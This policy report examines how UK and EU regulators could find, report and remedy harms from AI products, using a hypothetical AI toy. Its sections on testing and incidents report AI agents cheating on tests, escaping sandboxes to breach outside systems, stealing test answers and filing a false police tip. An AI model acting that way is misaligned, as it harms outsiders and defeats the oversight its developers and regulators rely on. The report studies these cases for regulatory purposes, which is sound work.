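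Even modest losses at each filter have a large combined effect. If half of all cases passed each of the six filters, only 1 in 64 would enter the database. By the rule of three, finding no household cases would then be consistent with up to about 190 real ones. If only a third passed each filter, that limit would rise to about 2,200. These pass rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, so the count cannot establish that harm is rare.

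The UK study's search missed at least one relevant case that had already made the news. In 2021 Amazon's Alexa, the assistant in its smart speakers, suggested that a child touch a coin to a live electrical plug as a "challenge". Jiao and colleagues include this case in their collection. Its absence from the UK study suggests that a regulator should search by type of device and type of harm as well as by industry. The case was also a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI.

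The EU's Safety Gate, through which national authorities warn each other about dangerous products, offers a partial check. Its entries are more reliable than press reports because an authority has investigated each product. In 2024 it circulated 4,137 alerts, nearly half of them about chemicals. But authorities mostly find the faults they test for, and testing a toy's paint for lead will not reveal what the toy says after half an hour of conversation. Safety Gate can include less familiar risks once an authority looks for them, such as the insecure children's smartwatch that Iceland reported in 2019.

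The low UK count is therefore some evidence that serious injuries are not frequent, because a fire or a death is likely to pass most of the filters. It provides very little evidence about anxiety, dependence or lost privacy. OPSS's *AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety* (2025) similarly describes the evidence of physical harm as limited and the evidence of other harm as growing. The study behind the UK count also dates from a time when few households owned products with generative AI, so even a perfect count would have been low.

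### Does a rising count mean more danger?

The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, more people use it, or journalists have become more interested in it. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted press reports into 14 themes and found that press attention shifts between them. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation on the monitor, found that the number of reported incidents was rising but their share of all AI events in the news was stable.

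That comparison helps correct for growing press coverage of AI, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of AI use. Journalists may also lose interest in familiar failures and report fewer of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper for insurers that compares incidents with usage, suggests that this growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater press attention.

Mengesha and colleagues propose asking a narrower question and estimating harm and exposure separately. The question specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They tested the method on conversations in which people in the US sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

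| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases of physical harm behind the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

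The OECD entries suggest a nearly tenfold increase, but most were duplicates or general articles about the problem. According to the estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, while their share of all conversations fell by almost half. Both results matter to a regulator because the falling share suggests that providers' safeguards were improving, while the rising total means that more people may have needed help.

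The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. OpenAI had also measured the rate of poor replies on deliberately difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The trend is more reliable than the totals if the error was similar in both years. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that the danger was escalating. In the remaining 32%, the data were inconclusive.

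A regulator could similarly ask in how many conversations each month the example toy gives dangerous advice to a child under six who asks about eating, medicine or fire. The company could estimate this number from a sample of conversations, with the parents' consent. If the number doubled because twice as many children owned the toy, the latest update would probably not be to blame.

The method works less well for deliberate attacks because attackers do not report how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify either trend.

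### What companies disclose

Providers can see much that journalists cannot, but few publish it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risk reports that US-listed companies must file for investors. They matched 1,901 incidents with reports from before and after the event, and the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed even the general type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next report.

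Companies disclosed the risks that could cost them money. Their filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or elections. For example, filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk involved when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut visits to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

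The companies may not have broken any rule, since these reports exist to inform investors. But a regulator cannot use them to fill gaps in press coverage, because both sources tend to miss slow and widely shared harms.

Companies' internal monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. A toy company that relied on its filter's logs would also need complaints from parents. Mandatory incident reporting could give regulators more of this evidence.

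### Tests that compare models

Incident records describe the past, and a new model may behave differently from the one that caused an incident. Tests can fill part of this gap. The first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025, estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. A regulator can see from such a trend that attacks on connected toys may soon require less skill, even if nobody has yet reported one.

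Other tests measure how models behave. In cybersecurity tests covered in the July 2026 edition of its trends report, the AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside a task's permitted scope or took a prohibited action. Another AI model searched the records for cheating and may have missed some, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. All five models tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers later asked the models about the cheating, the models admitted less than half the time that it was wrong.

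*Frontier Hazard Tracker* (Gray Swan, December 2026), a security startup's public record of its own safety tests, compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks. The rates below cover 25 scenarios, and East Money (December 2026) also reported them.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
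| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The tracker provides rates, not just a list of risks. In Gray Swan's tests, models differed too much for a regulator to treat "AI agents" as a single threat. The developer's name was not a reliable guide either, since Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. If the example toy could order storybooks, and its supplier switched to a cheaper model from the same developer, the risk could change greatly without any change to the toy.

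These test results do not show how often the models cheat in everyday use, which also depends on the tasks people give them. Averages over 25 scenarios can also hide differences between models. If each scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has the same 4% average as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model might be safe for a company that can avoid that kind of task. Regulators therefore need the results for each scenario. They should also be cautious about comparing these rates with the AI Security Institute's, which come from cybersecurity tests.

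### Risks that fall between regulators

A regulator may learn of a risk and still assume that someone else is responsible for it. OPSS oversees the example toy as a product and enforces the UK's security rules for connected devices. The Information Commissioner's Office oversees the use of personal data, including children's recordings. Neither is clearly responsible for a child's growing dependence on the toy's character. If the child talks to the same character on a website, OPSS has no power to regulate the character as a product.

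The evidence can be scattered in the same way. One family might complain to trading standards that a toy is frightening, another might report its recordings to the Information Commissioner's Office, and a third might take an anxious child to a doctor. Each organisation would see only one odd case. If all three used the same product name and model version in their records, somebody could connect the cases.

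MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project that looks for gaps in AI rules. It has matched more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents to categories of risk, industries and stages of a system's life. Legislators may have overlooked a category with few documents, but a large number does not show that a risk is well regulated, because a document can mention a risk without giving any authority the power to act on it.

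The map should name one lead regulator for each risk, even where several share the work. Where no regulator has the necessary powers, the map should record that gap, and the government can then decide whether to extend a regulator's powers or accept the gap.

### When to revise the map

Each estimate in the map needs a date and, where possible, the version of the model it describes. The regulator needs to review the map every year and set triggers for earlier reviews, such as a cluster of similar complaints, a large change in test results, or a new kind of product on sale.

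The UK study shows how quickly a map of AI threats can go out of date. Its research ended in September 2024 and found little evidence of actual harm from AI consumer products. Just over a year later, PIRG published its tests of a teddy bear that explained how to light a match. If the regulator's map had included a rule to review it when the first toys with language models went on sale, officials could have tested the bear themselves.

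## What should happen when a released system proves unsafe?

Suppose the example toy's March update contains a fault that no release test detected. The toy tells a child that medicine is a kind of sweet in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, which is about 1,000 times a day if it has 2 million conversations a day. The company has to discover the fault, report it to anyone who needs to know, and stop it. How much the law requires at each stage depends on the product and the kind of harm.

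### Finding the fault

Post-market monitoring means systematically collecting evidence about how a product behaves in use. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk. High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the provider must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, so these duties will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

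A full log of the toy would contain the text of each conversation, the model version, the standing instructions, the stored notes about the child and the filter's decisions. The company may need all of these to reproduce a reply. But EU and UK data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and a leak of the children's conversations could do more harm than many of the faults the log helps find.

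The company can reduce this conflict by keeping a random sample of conversations. If a fault occurs once in 2,000 conversations, a reviewer must read about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three. That is only 0.3% of one day's conversations, but at two minutes each, five people would need a full working week to read them. The toy would repeat the fault about 5,000 times in those five days.

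A targeted search is faster. Suppose the fault occurs only when a child mentions feeling ill, which happens in 2% of conversations. The fault then appears in 1 in 40 of those conversations, so reading about 120 of them gives the same 95% chance of finding it. One person could do that in four hours. But a targeted search finds only the kinds of fault the company thought to look for.

The company therefore needs both methods. Software could check every conversation as it happens and save the few that look dangerous. With the parents' consent, the company could also save a small random sample of the rest. It could delete the text after a month or two and keep the version numbers and filter decisions for longer, since they reveal little about a child. A button for saving and reporting the last conversation would let parents report some faults that both methods miss.

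Even a large search can miss an incident if it leaves out the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

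### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

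Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on public release, submitted the tip through a police web form. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of the killer.

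Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia case through a police website on 18 July. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police learned of it nine or ten days after that, on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

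Anthropic believes that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone. The difference matters for understanding the model, but a detective who received the tip would have wasted as much time either way.

### What the reporting laws cover

The main laws differ in what triggers a report and how quickly a company must send it.

| Law | Main triggers | Time allowed after the company becomes aware |
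|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| EU code of practice, most advanced models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
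| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A security flaw that an attacker is exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours; final report later |
| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks involving a frontier model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
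| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules on which the AI Act's reporting and monitoring duties for high-risk systems depend. Once the reporting duty takes effect, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, and that authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. Freshfields explains that an organisation using the system must report the incident itself if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the definition of a serious incident as vague. It covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", which could be read broadly. European Commission guidance, published in draft in 2025, is meant to clarify the definition with examples.

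Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have a separate duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines set by the code of practice: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The provider must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

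The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products and software, has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. ENISA (2026) explains that one notification can reach both the agency and the national cybersecurity teams in the countries where the product is available. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

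The Cyber Resilience Act would require the example toy's maker to issue a warning within 24 hours if a stranger exploited a security flaw to listen to a child, but not if the toy called medicine a sweet, because that involves no attack. Other EU product law partly fills this gap by requiring a maker that believes its toy is dangerous to immediately inform the authorities and correct the problem. A company that sells only a chatbot cannot be sure that this duty applies to it.

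### Would any of them have covered the false tip?

None of these laws seems to have required Anthropic to report the false tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not working as a high-risk system in the EU, and the tip caused no serious harm. The tip did not compromise a product's security or involve the kind of danger that California's law describes, and New York's law had not taken effect. If a spam filter had not stopped the tip and the police had arrested someone because of it, the EU's definition might have covered it as an indirect breach of fundamental rights.

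One of the other incidents is harder to classify. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. This could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code if it was serious enough and EU rules applied to the test. It probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers flaws in products on the market. That law also counts a flaw as exploited only if a "malicious actor" has used it, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*. An AI agent that breaks into a server to finish a task may have no malicious person behind it. Legislators could close this gap by defining exploitation as any use of a flaw without permission.

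Stricter deadlines would have made only a small difference to when the police received the tip. Anthropic told them within ten days of discovering the incident, which would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. No deadline in the table would have shortened the 72 days before the discovery, because each clock starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. A company that rarely checks its logs will therefore have little to report and will seldom be late. Companies need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report. Regulators should also ask when each incident happened and how the company found it, so that they can see long delays even when the company met its deadline.

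A false statement to the police is a near miss that other developers could learn from, and a short monthly summary of such cases would cost a large developer little. Reporting every odd reply, however, would overwhelm regulators with paperwork. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification.

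### Choosing a remedy

Once the toy company has found the medicine fault, it has several ways to stop it.

| Remedy | Advantage | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Quick, and needs no new model | The model may not always follow them, and other replies may change |
| Add a filter | Works even when the model makes the mistake | May block harmless replies, such as comforting a child who has a cold |
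| Return to the February version | Removes the fault if the update caused it | Brings back any faults that the update fixed; the supplier may no longer offer the old model |
| Restrict access | Can target the danger, for example by allowing only stories | Children and parents lose other functions |
| Withdraw the toy | Stops all of its conversations | Parents lose a product they paid for, and some children lose a companion |

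The best first step is usually the fastest one that reliably contains the harm, even if it is crude. The company could limit the toy to stories that same evening, return to the February version the next day, and then repair the March update without rushing. A new instruction alone would be a poor choice, because the company would not yet know how often the model followed it.

The company then has to check that the remedy worked. Waymo's taxis were still passing school buses when it finished its recall, so the number of toys updated would be weak evidence that the fault is fixed. If the company reviews 1,200 conversations in which a child feels ill and finds no instance of the fault, it can be 95% confident that the rate in that group has fallen from 1 in 40 to below 1 in 400. It would need to review more conversations to show that the rate was even lower.

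EU law is fairly flexible about remedies. The AI Act will require the provider of a non-compliant high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Makers of ordinary products such as kettles rarely have the option of disabling them. When a company recalls a consumer product, EU safety law generally entitles the buyer to choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. A remote update may count as a repair, but parents who no longer trust an AI toy may prefer a refund.

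After its October disclosure, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, changed its training, and built software that blocked all the disclosed actions in the company's tests. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also moved some evaluations offline. These steps protect outsiders, but an offline copy of the web is less like real use, so test results are a weaker guide to how the model will behave there. A model may also recognise the offline copy as a test more easily.

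### Users who depend on the old version

A remedy can hurt people who have come to depend on the system in their work or emotional lives. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they felt attached to the older model, so the company soon restored it for paying customers. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

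Children can also lose a companion this way. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its talking robot for children, would probably stop working because it relied on remote servers. A safety recall could affect a child much as that closure did, though Moxie had not proved unsafe.

This attachment makes the remedy harder to choose but doesn't rule out withdrawal. A child who loves the example toy will find losing it painful, but is also more likely to believe what it says about medicine, which makes the fault more dangerous. The company can soften the change by explaining it to parents in advance, keeping the toy's name and stories, and letting families save the memories. If the danger is immediate, the company has to act first and explain afterwards. For a slower harm, such as flattery, a few weeks' notice may be worth the extra exposure, especially for adults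 who use the system for work or to help with a disability.

### Weights that anyone can download

All of these remedies depend on somebody still controlling the system. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can delete the original file and publish a corrected one, but cannot find every copy or make its owner switch.

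Safeguards are equally hard to enforce on a downloaded model. A filter is usually separate software, which the user can leave out, and fine-tuning can weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. A licence may forbid this, but it is little use against someone the developer cannot identify.

Recall still works for products built on open weights. If the toy company ran a downloaded model on its own servers, it could repair or replace that model in every toy. Its toys could even be safer in one respect than those of a company that rents its model, because no supplier could change or withdraw the tested version. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model closely and let users keep a version they depend on. But people who want the dangerous behaviour have no reason to accept a fix.

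For open weights, most of the protection has to come before publication. A developer should test the model with its safeguards removed, as a determined user would run it. It could also offer the model through its own servers for some months first, so that it can correct faults before publishing the weights. This staged release would delay the benefits of openness, but the developer can't take the weights back once they are published.

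### Stopping a model before release

A company that stops a model before release avoids these difficulties, because no users depend on the model yet and no copies are in circulation. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

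OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and it had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. This suggests a delay need not be long or leave a company far behind, although outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from work on the problems in GPT-6.1. The decision also contrasts with April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite testers' doubts. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A company under more financial pressure could have released the same model, and no UK regulator has a general power to stop it.

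### The Commons committee's ten gaps

UK MPs have called for the government to address this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety:

1. No definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk
2. No legal power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims
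4. Too little control over training, containment and internal use before release
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory incident reporting
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. Inadequate liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee accepts that the AI Security Institute has great expertise, but points out that the institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. If the institute and a developer disagreed about whether a model was safe, the developer could release it anyway. The committee wants targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international agreement.

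Several of the gaps match problems in the incidents above. The false tip came from a company's internal test, so rules that covered only newly released products would have missed it. With mandatory reporting, it might have been disclosed sooner after its discovery, but better controls on internal testing could have prevented it. Government testing can also go wrong. The government's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

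The power to halt deployment is the most far-reaching of the proposed changes. Its main advantage is that a regulator could act quickly, while a company was still disputing the evidence. Product regulators can already order a dangerous toy off the market, and a chatbot in a browser may reach far more children. However, most leading developers are American or Chinese, as the committee acknowledges. A UK order could block a service for British users, but it would be much harder to enforce against a laboratory in California. It also would not stop people from using model weights they had already downloaded.

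An overly broad halt could also do harm. A power to suspend one version or function, for a fixed period and with a quick appeal, would take less evidence to justify than a power to suspend a whole service.

The government had not committed to such a power before the report appeared. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) agreed that the country could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks. The minister promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said that ministers would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. The team would help after an agent had caused damage, but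 it would not by itself have the authority to make a developer stop.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, described "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be. Byrne also reported that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so ministers should respond formally to the ten gaps by about mid-January 2027.

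## Is product safety the right model for AI?

The EU has regulated AI mainly by extending product safety law. Its AI Act takes conformity assessment, notified bodies and the CE mark from the rules for machines and toys, and applies them to systems such as software that ranks job applicants. Critics object that this approach starts too late, examines the wrong thing, protects rights badly or costs too much. Some would rather regulate the companies that develop AI, and others want society to become better at withstanding AI failures.

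### The case for extending product safety

One argument for product safety is that its institutions already exist. If the example toy proved dangerous, authorities could order it off the market with powers they already use against toys that contain too much lead. A new AI regulator would need years to build up staff, laboratories and legal precedents.

Product safety law also places duties on the company that can reduce the risk most cheaply. Parents cannot test the toy's filter on hundreds of dangerous replies, but the company can, and it can spread the cost across 100,000 toys. Legislators can also widen the law without replacing it, as the EU did when it extended product liability to software.

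The argument about institutions is much stronger for toys than for the most advanced AI models. The EU's AI Office, which oversees those models, gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. Before then, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. New rules on how the office gets access to a model and appoints independent experts took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. National authorities were also behind schedule. Caroli noted in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the AI Act can operate without technical standards but needs national enforcement bodies, which were not fully in place.

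### Harm before anything is sold

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that a product safety approach checks AI too late. A faulty brake line is little danger to the public until the car is on the road, but an advanced AI system could escape from its test environment and do harm before anyone decides whether to release it.

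*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour and confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible.

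Six months earlier, Kwon and Casper (2026) had explained in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why the law might miss such cases. They examine internal deployment, in which a company uses a system only within its own organisation. These systems often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access, for example to private code or to the machines that train new models. They may also change every day, so regulators have no release date to tie an assessment to. Customers and journalists never see these systems, and regulators cannot demand information about systems they do not know exist.

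California's SB 53 mentions internal use but leaves much of it to the developer's judgement. A large developer must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define "extensively". The developer also sends the state confidential summaries every quarter, without the underlying test data.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Three of its four types of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all of these conditions. They add that a company may be unable to tell whether a model deceived it until someone investigates,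 and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission is now finding out whether the AI Act can be applied to harm of this kind. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI's breach and the incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Office's questions to leading developers include whether their models can break out of the environments they run in.

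Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

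The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Both companies' agents were taking part in tests. The defence is weak for any model that was already on sale, because the tests came after its release. It is much stronger for the unreleased model. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report found that this model, a research model used only inside the company, had the broadest confirmed role in the breach.

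Lawyers have suggested several ways to bring such a model under the Act. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use. The exemption would then end once OpenAI's staff began to rely on the model for everyday work. However, the Act's definition refers to own use "in the Union", and OpenAI has its headquarters in California. The Act's wording on general-purpose models also mentions only placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper answer this second point by citing the preamble, which counts a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

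The Commission's guidelines instead treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* gives the example of a financial company whose staff use a model to prepare investment advice. The Act covers that model because it is essential to what clients receive, but does not cover a model that only helps employees draft internal reports. A research model that helped write the software behind ChatGPT would look more like the first example, but OpenAI could reply that its customers never depended on the research model.

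The Commission also considers that a provider's duties begin with the large training run at the start of a model's development, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. This covers the earlier development of a model that the company later releases in the EU, but a company that never released its strongest model could argue that its duties for that model had never begun. A weaker public model would then face closer supervision than a stronger private one, which would give the company a reason to keep the stronger one private.

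If the Commission's interpretation fails, legislators could rewrite the exemption. Kwon and Casper propose that internal use of a system should trigger the same safety requirements as selling a comparable one, and Korzekwa accepts that rules resembling product safety could be part of a good approach. Legislators would need to draft a narrower exemption carefully. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics whose work falls outside the research exceptions already face the same obligations as Google or Meta.

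Rewriting the exemption would not solve the detection problem. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents. The timing objection therefore succeeds against rules that depend on a product's release, at least for the few companies whose unreleased models can attack outsiders. It is weak for the example toy, because a prototype in a laboratory cannot give a child bad advice.

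### Can anyone assess a model without a purpose?

Safety assessments start from a product's foreseeable uses, but a general-purpose model can write a bedtime story, a contract or a computer virus. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can judge such a model's safety without knowing the context in which it is used. A persuasive email may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and the model usually lacks the information needed to distinguish them. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put more defences outside the model, for instance in the filters that check incoming email.

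This is right about misuse that depends on facts unavailable to the model, but other dangers depend heavily on the model itself. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, some models cheated far more often than others in the same scenarios. GPT-4o's flattery also came from its training, and a company that built a product on it could have done little except choose another model.

Regulators can assess an AI application separately from the model it uses. A company that builds a toy on a language model has chosen a purpose and an audience, so an authority can ask whether the toy is safe for young children. The model's supplier can test for dangers that could arise in many products, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks, and tell its customers what it found. This division fails if the supplier withholds its results or changes the model without notice. It also doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots,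 which reach the public without another company narrowing their use.

### Can a certificate protect a right?

The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* (2025) that the two aims fit together badly. An engineer can set a maximum temperature for the handle of an air fryer, but rights often have to be weighed against other rights and interests, and the result depends on the circumstances.

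Suppose a program shortlists 20% of the men who apply for a job and 15% of the women, because it favours applicants who can lift heavy boxes. An employer may be able to justify this for a warehouse job that involves lifting all day, but almost certainly not for an office job. The software is identical in both cases, so a certificate issued before the sale could not show whether either employer had discriminated.

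The certificate could still help by recording the difference in the system's results for men and women, which a rejected applicant would struggle to discover alone. A court could then decide whether the employer had a good reason for the difference. The AI Act also leaves equality and data protection law in force, and will require some organisations to assess the effect on people's rights before they use a high-risk system. Certification therefore provides evidence about rights, but it would do harm if courts or employers treated a CE mark as proof that a decision was fair.

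### Do the rules cost too much?

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act overregulates and is badly designed. The same technical standards are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works for one may be nearly useless for another. Few notified bodies are qualified to assess a product under several laws at once. In Raposo's view, postponing the rules for high-risk systems has only prolonged companies' uncertainty.

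Raposo gives no figures for costs or benefits, and nobody can yet measure the benefit of high-risk duties that have not started. The argument is strongest on who bears the cost, since complicated rules favour companies with plenty of lawyers. If an assessment cost £200,000 a year, it would add £2 a year to the cost of each of the 100,000 toys in the example. A competitor with 1,000 toys in use would pay £200 a year for each.

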